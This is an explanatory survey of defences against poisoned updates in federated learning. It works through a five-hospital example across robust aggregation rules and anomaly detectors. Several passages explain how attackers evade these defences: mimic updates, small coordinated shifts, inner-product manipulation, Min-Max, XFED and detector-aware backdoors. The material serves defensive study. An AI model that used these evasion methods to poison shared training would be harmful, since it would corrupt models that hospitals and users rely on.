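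*VerifiableFL* (2024) points out that claims about a federated model depend on the reputations of the model provider and every data provider. Sealed hardware or cryptographic proofs could tie a check to the data the client actually trained on, but they would not show whether a scan labelled "clear" came from a patient without a tumour.

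## Can a different way of averaging keep poisoned updates from mattering?

Even if Hospital E falsifies every check on its data, it still has to send an update. Robust aggregation limits how far that update can move the result. eCampusOntario's *Defences for Federated Learning*, a chapter in an open textbook, distinguishes this approach from methods that look for malicious clients and give them less weight.

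Suppose each of the five hospitals reports the change it wants for one parameter. Four honest hospitals send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.075. Hospital E sends −10. With equal weights, the mean of all five is −1.14, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that every weighted sum with non-zero weights has this weakness, because one client that knows the other updates can make the sum equal any vector it chooses. Federated Averaging is such a sum, and the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as vulnerable to deceitful updates, uneven data and outliers.

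Let $n$ be the number of clients, $f$ the number of bad clients, $d$ the number of parameters and $x_i$ the update from client $i$.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter $j$ separately:

$$g_j = \text{median}(x_{1,j}, \ldots, x_{n,j})$$

In the example, the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if Hospital E sent −10,000. As long as fewer than half of the clients are bad, the median always stays within the range of the honest values.

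The trimmed mean removes the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{x\in U_j} x$$

where $U_j$ is the set of values that remain. With $k=1$ the server drops −10 and 1.4 and gets 0.967. The rule needs $f \le k < n/2$, a condition that *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) spells out. The server therefore needs to know roughly how many clients are bad, as *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out, and it has no direct way to find out.

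Both rules weight every client equally, so Hospital E gains nothing by overstating the number of scans it holds. But a hospital with ten times as many patients as another also counts no more than the smaller one.

Combining updates one parameter at a time helps when the faults are scattered. Suppose each of five hospitals corrupts a different parameter. Every update then contains a bad number, so a rule that returns one hospital's whole update must return a bad number. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no such rule is robust to this kind of corruption. The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately, and at least four of the five values for each parameter are good.

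### Comparing whole updates

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points:

$$\text{GM}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert v - x_i\rVert$$

Minimizing the squared distances would give the plain mean. Without the square, each point pulls on the result equally hard, however far away it is, so −10 pulls no harder than 0.8. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1.0. With many parameters, it has no formula, so Robust Federated Averaging (RFA) approximates it by passing over the updates several times. RFA also needs the bad clients to be a minority.

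Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the updates it receives. A simpler version would choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat it. In the example, suppose a sixth hospital colludes with Hospital E. If E sends −100, the average of its value and the four honest ones is −19.14. If the sixth hospital then sends −19.14, its value is also the average of all six, so the simpler rule chooses it.

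The server can also examine every possible group of $n-f$ updates and average the most tightly clustered one. This is robust but too slow to be practical. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculate that with 57 clients, 27 of them bad, a server checking a billion groups per second would need more than five months for one round.

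Krum instead scores each update only by its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i\to j} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $x_i$. The lowest score wins. With five clients and one bad one, each update has two neighbours. The honest updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 score 0.13, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, while −10 scores 237.64, so Krum returns 1.0. The rule requires $2f+2<n$, which five clients only just satisfy when one is bad. Its cost grows with the square of the number of clients, because the server compares every pair. Five hospitals make ten pairs, but a round with 6,500 phones makes about 21 million.

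Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, and in the example with $m=4$ it returns 1.075, the honest mean. Practitioners tend to prefer it, but Blanchard and colleagues left open whether ranking the updates once and averaging the best ones is provably resilient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changed the scoring to use $n-f-1$ neighbours, which raises the tolerance to $f<n/2$. With this change, Krum would return 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the example. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although the 2022 paper had already bounded, by a different measure, how far its version's output can be from the honest average.

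Rules based on distance have a weakness in large models. Two honest updates usually differ a little in every parameter, and over $d$ parameters these differences add up to a distance that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. A bad client can put all of that distance into one parameter and still look as close as an honest client. With 1.7 million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 1,300, so that one parameter could be wrong by roughly 1,300 times the usual difference between honest updates in a single parameter.

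El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to close this gap. It has two steps:

1. It runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time setting the chosen update aside, until it has $\theta = n-2f$ updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the chosen updates and averages the $\theta - 2f$ values closest to that median.

An extreme value for one parameter may survive the first step but not the second. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Bulyan reduces an attacker's leeway from the order of $\sqrt{d}$ to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. However, it needs $n \ge 4f+3$ clients, or seven to tolerate one bad client, so the five hospitals cannot use it. Discarding updates also slows learning. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) proves that a faster variant, multi-Bulyan, learns at $(n-f)/n$ of the speed of averaging, which is close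 to full speed when few clients are bad.

### Limiting the length of each update

Norm bounding keeps the plain mean but first shortens any update longer than a limit $C$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right)$$

This is the clipping step of differentially private training, and eCampusOntario describes the two together, with Gaussian noise added after the clipping. If a client replaces one update with another, both have length at most $C$ after clipping, so they differ by at most $2C$. The mean divides that difference by $n$, and therefore moves by at most

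$$\frac{2C}{n}$$

With $C=2$, Hospital E's −10 counts as −2 and the mean is 0.46. If E sent +10 instead, it would count as 2 and the mean would be 1.26. The two means differ by 0.8, which equals $2C/n$.

With norm bounding, $f$ bad clients can move the mean by at most $2fC/n$. The method needs no assumption about $f$, but the damage it allows grows with $f$. One phone among 6,500 can move the mean by only about $0.0003C$, while one hospital in five can move it by $0.4C$. The limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who takes part in every round can push in the same direction each time. A smaller $C$ reduces the damage but also shortens honest updates.

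Centred clipping measures length from a guess $v$ of the right answer, such as the previous round's result, instead of from zero:

$$\text{CC}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - v)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

If the previous result was 1.0 and the radius $\tau$ is 0.5, Hospital E's −10 counts as 0.5 and the rule returns 0.96. Norm bounding is the special case $v=0$. If the honest updates change little between rounds, $\tau$ can be much smaller than $C$. One client can move the result by at most $2\tau/n$, so a smaller $\tau$ reduces the influence of a poisoned update.

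Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, recommend centred clipping for practical use. However, the proof they cite covers at most 10% bad clients, so it doesn't cover one bad hospital in five. The right clipping radius also depends on how far apart the honest updates are, which changes during training. Karimireddy et al. used a simple fixed rule for the radius in their experiments and left an adaptive version as an open question.

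The table lists each rule's assumptions, its drawbacks, and the result it returns in the example. In the last column, Hospital E sends 4.0 instead of −10.

| Rule | Bad clients it allows for | Server's work per round | E sends −10 | E sends 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | none | about $nd$ | −1.14 | 1.66 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f<n/2$ | about $nd$ | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | $f$ up to the number dropped at each end | about $nd$, plus sorting | 0.967 | 1.167 |
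| Geometric median (RFA) | $f<n/2$ | about $nd$, several times over | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Krum | $2f+2<n$ | about $n^2(d+\log n)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, four kept | $f<n/2$ with the later scoring | as for Krum | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| Bulyan | $4f+3\le n$ | repeated runs of Krum | too few clients | too few clients |
| Norm bounding, $C=2$ | no fixed number | about $nd$ | 0.46 | 1.26 |
| Centred clipping, $v=1$, $\tau=0.5$ | proof covers up to 10% | about $nd$ | 0.96 | 1.16 |

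### When the outlier is honest

Suppose Hospital E sends 4.0 because it is a specialist hospital whose patients call for a larger change. Nobody is attacking, and the right answer is the mean of all five values, 1.66. Krum and Multi-Krum return what they returned for −10, so E's patients have no influence on the result. The trimmed mean drops 4.0 as well. The median is the same as it would be if E had sent 1.5, because both values are above the middle. The two clipping rules keep part of E's contribution, for the same reason that they kept part of the attack.

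These rules work by finding an update that represents the majority, and with non-IID data there may be none. Karimireddy and colleagues give an extreme case in which almost half of the clients hold the value 1 and the others hold −1. With three clients at −1 and two at 1, the mean is −0.2, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return −1. Training with these rules can exclude the minority's data in every round. In one of their tests, which had no attackers, a model trained with the coordinate-wise median learned to recognize only the two or three most common of the ten digits.

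The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k \in \text{bucket } i} x_k, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{Rule}(y_1,\ldots,y_{\lceil n/s\rceil})$$

Averaging makes the inputs more alike, and shuffling keeps the same client from losing out in every round. With $s=2$, there are 15 ways to group five hospitals into two pairs and a single. When E sends 4.0, the median over the buckets lies between 1.0 and 1.4, depending on the grouping. Its average over all 15 groupings is 1.2, which is a little closer to 1.66 than the ordinary median of 1.1 is. When E sends −10, the average is 0.95.

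Bucketing can also raise the share of bad inputs, because one bad client can spoil the average of its whole bucket. One bad hospital in five becomes one bad bucket in three. In general, bucketing divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$ but can multiply the share of bad inputs by $s$. The theory for Krum with bucketing requires the share of bad buckets to stay below a quarter, so it doesn't cover the five hospitals. The two medians can tolerate any share below a half.

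*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) argues that bucketing reduces the differences only on average. An unlucky shuffle may not reduce them at all, and those rounds give an attacker the best opportunity. The paper proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. This method has a worst-case guarantee, but it does not help an isolated specialist. In the example, the four ordinary hospitals all end up with 1.075 and Hospital E with 1.875, so the median is 1.075.

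### What the convergence guarantees promise

Blanchard and colleagues require the combined update to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient $g$, and to have bounded variability. Krum meets this requirement if

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g\rVert, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n+f^2+\frac{f^2(f+2)}{n-2f-2}\right)$$

where $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the standard deviation of an honest update. For five clients with one bad one, $\eta$ is about 4.24. The four honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.25, and $4.24 \times 0.25 = 1.06$ is just below their mean of 1.075. If we take that mean as the gradient, the condition only just holds.

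This condition will stop holding as training goes on, because the gradient shrinks towards zero near a good model and the noise does not. Larger batches of examples reduce the noise, and differential privacy adds to it. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) lists such a condition for each standard rule it tests. Blanchard and colleagues prove that training reaches a region where the model's error is almost flat. El Mhamdi and colleagues stress that this is not enough for neural networks, because their error has many flat regions and an attacker can steer training to a bad one.

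Both results assume IID data. With IID data, robustness is fairly cheap. Suppose each client holds $N$ examples. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, show that for strongly convex problems (those with a single bowl-shaped minimum) no method can have an error smaller than about

$$\frac{f/n}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term is the ordinary error from having a limited number of examples, and the first is the price of the bad clients. For five hospitals with 2,000 scans each and one bad hospital, the terms are about 0.0045 and 0.01. Ten times the data would make both about three times smaller. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the coordinate-wise median as long as each client has enough examples.

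When clients' data differ, more data does not solve the problem. Suppose four hospitals send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is poison, the four honest hospitals agree exactly, so a robust rule has to return 0. But the bad hospital might be one of those that sent 0, in which case the honest mean is 0.25 and the same answer is wrong. The server sees identical numbers in both cases. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by its worst squared error relative to the variance among the honest updates:

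$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2} \ \ge\ \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

Here $F$ is the rule, $S$ is any set of $n-f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar{x}_S$ is their mean. The lower bound holds for every rule. For five clients, one of them bad, it is 1/3, the same ratio as in the example with four zeros. The guarantees for actual rules are looser: Bareilles and colleagues show that $\kappa^*$ is at most 4.43 for Multi-Krum with four updates kept and at most 7.77 for Krum. By comparison, if the server knew which hospitals were honest, picking one of them at random would give an expected squared error of 1 on this scale.

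Karimireddy and colleagues carry this problem over to the trained model. Let $\delta = f/n$ be the share of bad clients, and let $\zeta^2$ bound how much the honest clients' gradients differ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\lVert \nabla f_j(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le \zeta^2$$

where $f_j$ is the error on client $j$'s data and $f(w)$ the average over honest clients. They prove that for any training algorithm there are clients for which

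$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(\hat{w})\rVert^2 \ge \Omega(\delta\zeta^2)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the finished model and $\Omega$ hides a constant. At the best model this gradient would be zero, so training stops short of it however many rounds it runs. The damage grows with both the share of bad clients and the differences between good ones. If the honest updates in the example were exact gradients, counting the specialist's 4.0 among them would raise the variance from 0.047 to 1.41, or thirty times.

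With a suitable robust rule, training gets as close as the lower bound permits, up to constants. After $T$ rounds the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

$$c\,\delta\zeta^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF^0}{T}\left(c\,\delta+\frac{1}{n}\right)} + \frac{LF^0}{T}$$

where $c$ measures the quality of the rule, $\sigma$ is now the noise within one client's gradient, $L$ is how fast the gradient can change, and $F^0$ is how far the starting error is above the minimum. The last two terms disappear as $T$ grows, and the first remains.

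A model large enough to fit every honest client's data at once can avoid the lower bound. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero, and a bad update becomes easier to notice towards the end of training. The differences between honest gradients must stay below $B^2\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2$ instead of the fixed $\zeta^2$, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$. Karimireddy and colleagues think that large models can usually fit everybody's data, but a specialist makes the condition hard to meet. Even with $c=1$ and one bad client in six, $B^2$ has to be below 0.1, and it is 0.51 for the five honest updates that include 4.0. If radiologists at two hospitals label the same borderline shadow differently, no model can fit both labels, however large it is.

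Every guarantee that depends on $f$ also assumes that $f$ is set correctly. This is easier for a consortium that knows it has five members than for the operator of a server that recruits phones, who may not know how many of them belong to one attacker.

### Poison within the normal spread

The value −10 is a poor attack because every robust rule limits or removes it. Suppose Hospital E instead sends 0.8, the same as the lowest honest hospital. The plain mean is now 1.02, close to the honest mean of 1.075. The median and trimmed mean are still 1.0 and 0.967, because both had already treated −10 only as the lowest value. But Krum now returns 0.8, because it favors updates that are close to others and the two matching updates are at distance zero from each other. Krum's result is now further from the honest mean than it was when E sent −10, and further than the plain mean is.

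Karimireddy and colleagues call copying an honest client like this a mimic attack. The copy is identical to a legitimate update, so the server cannot filter it out by its content. In their non-IID test, Krum and both medians did worse under this attack than plain averaging.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that exploits the same weakness without copying any client. The defences it targets assume that honest updates are IID, and it measures the size of the attack in standard deviations of those updates. A few clients that all shift their values slightly in the same direction can stay within the normal spread and still bias the result. Bulyan does not prevent this, because it combines Krum with a trimming step and the shifted updates get past both.

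The bias in one round is small, but it accumulates. The mean of the four honest updates has a standard error of 0.125. Random errors of that size partly cancel, so they add up to about 1.25 over 100 rounds, while a constant bias of 0.1 adds up to 10 unless later honest updates push the model back. A server that checks each round separately may never detect an update that looks wrong.

Inner-product manipulation exploits the fact that an update can be close to the honest mean without pointing in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues explain that rules such as Krum and the coordinate-wise median limit the distance but do not ensure the direction. The danger is greatest late in training, when the honest mean is small. Subtracting 0.975 from each value in the last example gives honest updates of −0.175, 0.025, 0.125 and 0.425, with a mean of 0.1. Hospital E again sends the lowest value. Krum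 returns −0.175, about one standard deviation from the honest mean, and the model steps in the wrong direction.

In the Min-Max attack, the attacker looks for the most harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the original example, Hospital E can send any update from 0.8 to 1.4. If an honest specialist is at 4.0, the range extends from 0.8 to 4.0. Differences between patients that cause robust rules to discard good data therefore also give an attacker a wider range of updates that don't stand out.

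One way to reduce this room is to make honest updates less noisy. With *worker momentum*, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t$$

Momentum averages each client's updates over roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds. With $\beta = 0.9$, a standard deviation of 0.25 that came only from random sampling would fall to about 0.06. Averaging does not shrink a constant bias, so an attacker has to use a smaller bias to stay hidden in the reduced noise. Centred clipping also uses history, by measuring each update from the previous result, and it limits even shifts that cannot be identified as malicious.

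Momentum does not reduce lasting differences between hospitals' patients. In Karimireddy and colleagues' non-IID experiments, momentum alone was not enough against these attacks and had to be combined with bucketing. It also requires clients to return round after round, which hospitals do but phones mostly don't.

None of these guarantees covers backdoors. They concern the average error over all the honest clients' data, which a backdoor on rare inputs hardly changes, and Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe backdoor attacks that keep the update within a norm limit, and others that change only parameters honest clients rarely use. Norm bounding would shrink a change to those rarely used parameters but not remove it. A coordinate-wise median would remove the change if only one hospital in five made it, but would also remove a change that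 only the specialist hospital made for its own patients.

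## Can the server tell which client is sending poisoned updates?

Anomaly detection tries to identify which client is sending poisoned updates, whereas robust aggregation only limits their effect. If detection showed that Hospital E's updates were poisoned, the server could exclude the hospital from later rounds, or someone could ask its staff to check the import script. Excluding the right client would also stop the small, steady bias that a trimmed mean lets through.

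Every detector relies on a signal that is supposed to differ between good and bad clients. Most require access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides from the server.

### Similarity between clients

In Auror, which Shen, Tople and Saxena published in 2016, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter into two groups. If the groups are far apart, it treats the parameter as informative. It labels a client malicious, and trains without it, if the client lands in the smaller group for most of the informative parameters. This assumes that honest clients are in the majority and have similar data. If four hospitals send values near 1 and an honest specialist sends 4, the specialist is the smaller group. An attacker whose values stay close to everyone else's never forms a separate group. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey of attacks and defences that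 even crude attacks, such as sending random noise, still have a notable effect against basic outlier detectors like Auror.

FoolsGold, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), is meant for an attacker who controls many clients, known as sybils. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server adds up each client's past updates into a history $h_i$ and measures the angle between histories by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A client's weight starts from

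$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j)$$

and the server then rescales the weights, with a correction for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. Two clients whose histories have a cosine of 0.98 start with a weight of 0.02. Adding more sybils does not help the attacker, so the method doesn't need an honest majority. But it cannot detect Hospital E acting alone, and it may penalise two general hospitals in the same city for having similar patients. Attackers can also make their updates less alike. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor attack that splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client a different one.

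FLAME, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2022), relies on honest updates resembling each other. The server groups updates by the angles between them, keeps a group that contains more than half of the clients, and discards the rest. It then shortens long updates to the median length and adds random noise to weaken any backdoor that got through. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that send near-identical updates, whereas FLAME is more likely to keep them. FLAME fails if attackers are the majority, or if their updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. It also discards updates from honest clients whose data differ from those of most other clients.

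### Comparison with data the server trusts

FLTrust, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021), gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset. In each round the server trains on it and gets a reference update $g_0$. Every client's update $g_i$ then receives a trust score:

$$TS_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr)$$

The server rescales each update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their scores:

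$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is $(1, 0)$. A hospital that sends $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 0.8. If Hospital E sends $(-10, 0)$, it scores 0. If it sends $(3, 4)$, the server shortens the update from length 5 to length 1 and gives it a score of 0.6. An honest specialist that sends $(0, 2)$ also scores 0, although its update does not conflict with the server's.

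FLTrust works without an honest majority because the server supplies the standard of comparison, but it depends on how well the root dataset represents all the clients' data. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) built the root dataset from 100 random training examples, balanced between classes, and found FLTrust the most consistent of the defences they tested. When they made the root dataset less balanced, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.91% to 61.9%. They also object that storing client data on the server breaks a basic principle of federated learning. The five hospitals could ask radiologists to label 100 public scans instead, but those might include very few children.

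FLTrust performed much worse in other experiments. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 56.5%, and Min-Max reduced it to 53.4%. When Mouri and colleagues ran the same attacks on the same dataset with 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by only 8.7 and 7.7 points. The two studies used different networks and numbers of clients, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how FLTrust would perform for a hospital consortium.

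### Consistency over time

FLDetector (2022) checks whether a client's updates are consistent from one round to the next. If the server knows how the shared model has moved since the last round, it can predict what an honest client should send now:

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of how fast gradients change as the parameters change. The server measures how far each client's actual update is from the prediction, averages the error over several rounds, and checks whether the clients fall into more than one group. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

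In the earlier one-parameter example, if a client flipped its labels before the first round, FLDetector always predicts its updates correctly. If the client starts flipping halfway through, its gradient jumps by 0.5 once and then becomes predictable again. FLDetector is therefore better suited to detecting falsified updates that change erratically than a dataset that was wrong from the start. A real network is less regular, so poisoned data may leave some trace. PoisonedFL, an attack that Mouri and colleagues describe, keeps its updates pointing the same way throughout training, which should also make them easier to predict. Like worker momentum, FLDetector needs clients that take part in many rounds.

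### Spectral outliers

Divide-and-Conquer, or DnC, comes from *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the average update $\bar x$, and finds the direction $v$ along which the updates vary most (the top singular vector). Each client's outlier score is

$$s_i = \langle x_i - \bar x,\ v\rangle^2$$

The server removes the clients with the highest scores, repeats this with other random subsets, and averages only the clients that survived every time.

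Measuring updates along a direction that combines many parameters can expose attacks that look harmless when each parameter is checked separately. Suppose several attackers shift each of 10,000 parameters by 0.1 standard deviations. The combined shift along that direction is $0.1\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$ standard deviations. If the noise in honest updates is independent between parameters, it stays at about one standard deviation in the same direction.

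With non-IID data, the direction of greatest variation may instead reflect the difference between a children's hospital and the others. Like the trimmed mean, DnC needs an estimate of the number of attackers. If the estimate is one and all five hospitals are honest, DnC still removes at least one hospital's update.

### Traces of the training data

DeepSight, by Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), infers something about a client's data from its update. The last layer of a classifier has one output unit for each class, and training on a class tends to change that class's unit most. The server computes how the change is distributed:

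$$C_k = \frac{E_k^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}, \qquad E_k = |\Delta b_k| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{k,h}|$$

where $\Delta b_k$ and $\Delta w_{k,h}$ are the changes to the bias and weights of unit $k$. A client that trained mostly on examples with the attacker's chosen label should show a change concentrated in few units. DeepSight also feeds random inputs to each client's model and compares the outputs, then groups clients that seem to have similar data and removes groups with too many suspicious members.

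The DeepSight paper assumes that backdoored training data are less varied than honest data. This assumption fails for a clinic that treats a single disease, because its honest data also lack variety. It can also fail when an attacker mixes in ordinary examples from many classes. The paper argues that this dilution weakens the backdoor, so clipping can counter the poisoned updates that get past the filter.

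### Other clients as judges

FLShield (2024) uses the honest clients' data to test updates, so the server needs no dataset of its own. The server combines updates into representative models and sends these to clients acting as validators. Each validator reports how a model changes the error on each class in its own data, and the server uses the reports to decide which updates to accept. Checking each class separately can reveal an attack on one class that barely changes overall accuracy. But enough dishonest validators can mislead the server, and honest ones can only test a model on the kinds of cases they have. If most of the children go to Hospital E, the other four hospitals may have too few children's scans to notice that E's labels are wrong.

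*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) replaces the validators with synthetic examples. Each client keeps the first part of its network private and sends the server the rest, a classifier, along with a generator that imitates the private part's output. The server combines the generators, produces artificial features for each class, and runs every client's classifier on them. It removes classifiers that score badly or whose outputs differ too much from the others'. However, the server combines all the generators before removing any classifiers, so malicious clients help produce the features used to test them. The paper's proof that training converges also assumes that the server correctly separates honest from malicious clients in most rounds.

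### Two detectors from 2025 and 2026

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server learn what honest updates look like during an initial period. In these "safe rounds" it takes the last-layer gradient from every client, computes how similar they are, and splits the clients into two groups. It treats the larger, denser group as honest and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its similarity scores. After the safe rounds, it accepts a client only if

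$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $\text{sim}_i$ is the client's similarity score and $z_\alpha$ a fixed cut-off.

The experiments used 50 clients with non-IID data, half of which took part in each round, and the attackers relabelled one class as another. On CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network-traffic records, with 5% malicious clients and five safe rounds, the model recognised 79.5% of the attacked class with GShield, 36.2% with FLAME and 14.6% with the trimmed mean. These differences match the 43% to 65% improvement claimed in the abstract, so that claim describes percentage points in one setting. The same figures appear in the paper's text for a different dataset. With 25% malicious clients, the model recognised 76.8% of the attacked class with GShield and less than 1% with every competing method.

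GShield's advantage was smaller on images. On Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) with 25% malicious clients, the model recognised 92.3% of the attacked class with GShield and 88.8% with the trimmed mean. Small gaps between methods may mean little, because the network-traffic results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. For example, FLAME did twice as well with 10% malicious clients as with 5%.

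GShield depends on the safe rounds being free of attackers. If Hospital E's labels were already wrong before the first round, its updates help define what counts as normal. The profile also stays fixed, although gradients change during training. Sameera and colleagues leave updating the profile to future work, along with handling backdoors and attackers who adapt.

EnCAgg starts from a few clients that the server knows to be honest, at least two and at most half of the honest ones. The server works in six steps:

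1. It reduces every update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It sets a search radius from the distances between the clients it trusts.
3. It groups updates that have enough neighbours within that radius, and identifies the honest group by its closeness to the trusted clients.
4. It discards the other groups, and any member of the honest group that is too far from every trusted client. It keeps isolated updates for now.
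5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, to connect it with isolated but honest updates nearby. The server then groups everything again.
6. It averages the real updates in the final honest group, with equal weights.

With 20 clients and no attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 82.0% of plain averaging. When 60% of clients were malicious and used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it still reached 80.7%, while every other method fell to about 20% or less. Much of this advantage comes from EnCAgg's trusted clients, because most of the other methods assume that the majority is honest. A consortium would first have to establish, without inspecting anyone's data, that at least two members have clean data and will keep behaving honestly.

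### Attackers who know the detector, and attackers who don't

An attacker who knows which signal the detector uses can try to control it. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a backdoor attack in which the malicious client adds the detector's measure of suspicion to its own training objective, so that it learns the backdoor while keeping that measure low. The papers on FoolsGold, FLAME, FLTrust, FLDetector, DnC and FLShield each include at least one test against an attacker who adapts to the defence. In those tests, the defence's designers also chose the attack, so a weak attack could make the defence look stronger than it is. Auror's threat model covers only clients that corrupt their data, so it leaves out a client that tailors its update to the detector.

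In EnCAgg's test, for example, the attacker knew the detector's rule and the honest clients' gradients. The detector checks only two directions, so the attacker hid the harmful change in all the others. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with at most 76.1% for the other methods. But plain averaging, which has no defence, kept 73.1%. An attacker with 60% of the clients can do far more damage than that to a plain average, so this attack was well short of the worst case. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a trade-off between doing harm and staying hidden, but a stronger attacker might balance the two better.

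The XFED attack needs much less information. Each malicious client has only its own data and the shared models it has received. It has no information about the defence and does not communicate with the other attackers. It computes an honest result, then moves it in the opposite direction by a distance it estimates from how much the shared model has moved before. Malware could do this on many phones without a central controller that a firewall might detect.

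The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the stronger of XFED's two versions, with 20% malicious clients.

| Defence | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Phone movement data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 93.3% → 14.1% | 84.3% → 16.7% | 94.9% → 38.7% |
| FoolsGold | 94.8% → 58.7% | 85.2% → 31.7% | 97.2% → 90.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% → 82.1% | 81.6% → 59.6% | 96.5% → 86.0% |
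| FLTrust | 95.5% → 88.1% | 80.2% → 71.4% | 96.1% → 94.2% |

Mouri and colleagues found that 5% malicious clients were enough to break FLAME and FoolsGold on MNIST. FLTrust probably holds up better because it compares each update with the server's own and gives a reversed update a low score or none. They recommend Multi-Krum when no root dataset is available and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

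The FLAME results should be read with caution because the tests may have used a variant of it. Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as removing updates that are too far from the current model, and the EnCAgg paper describes it as grouping updates within random subsets of clients, but neither description matches its published design. The other results are still worrying, because a detector can fail against attackers who know nothing about it. XFED aims only to lower accuracy, so the experiments do not show how these detectors would handle uncoordinated backdoors.

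### When most of the flagged clients are honest

Suppose 1,000 clients take part and 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious clients and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 9.5 malicious clients on average, and 5% of 990, or 49.5, honest ones:

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 49.5} = \frac{9.5}{59} \approx 16\%$$

About five in six of the flagged clients are honest. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half of the flagged clients to be malicious.

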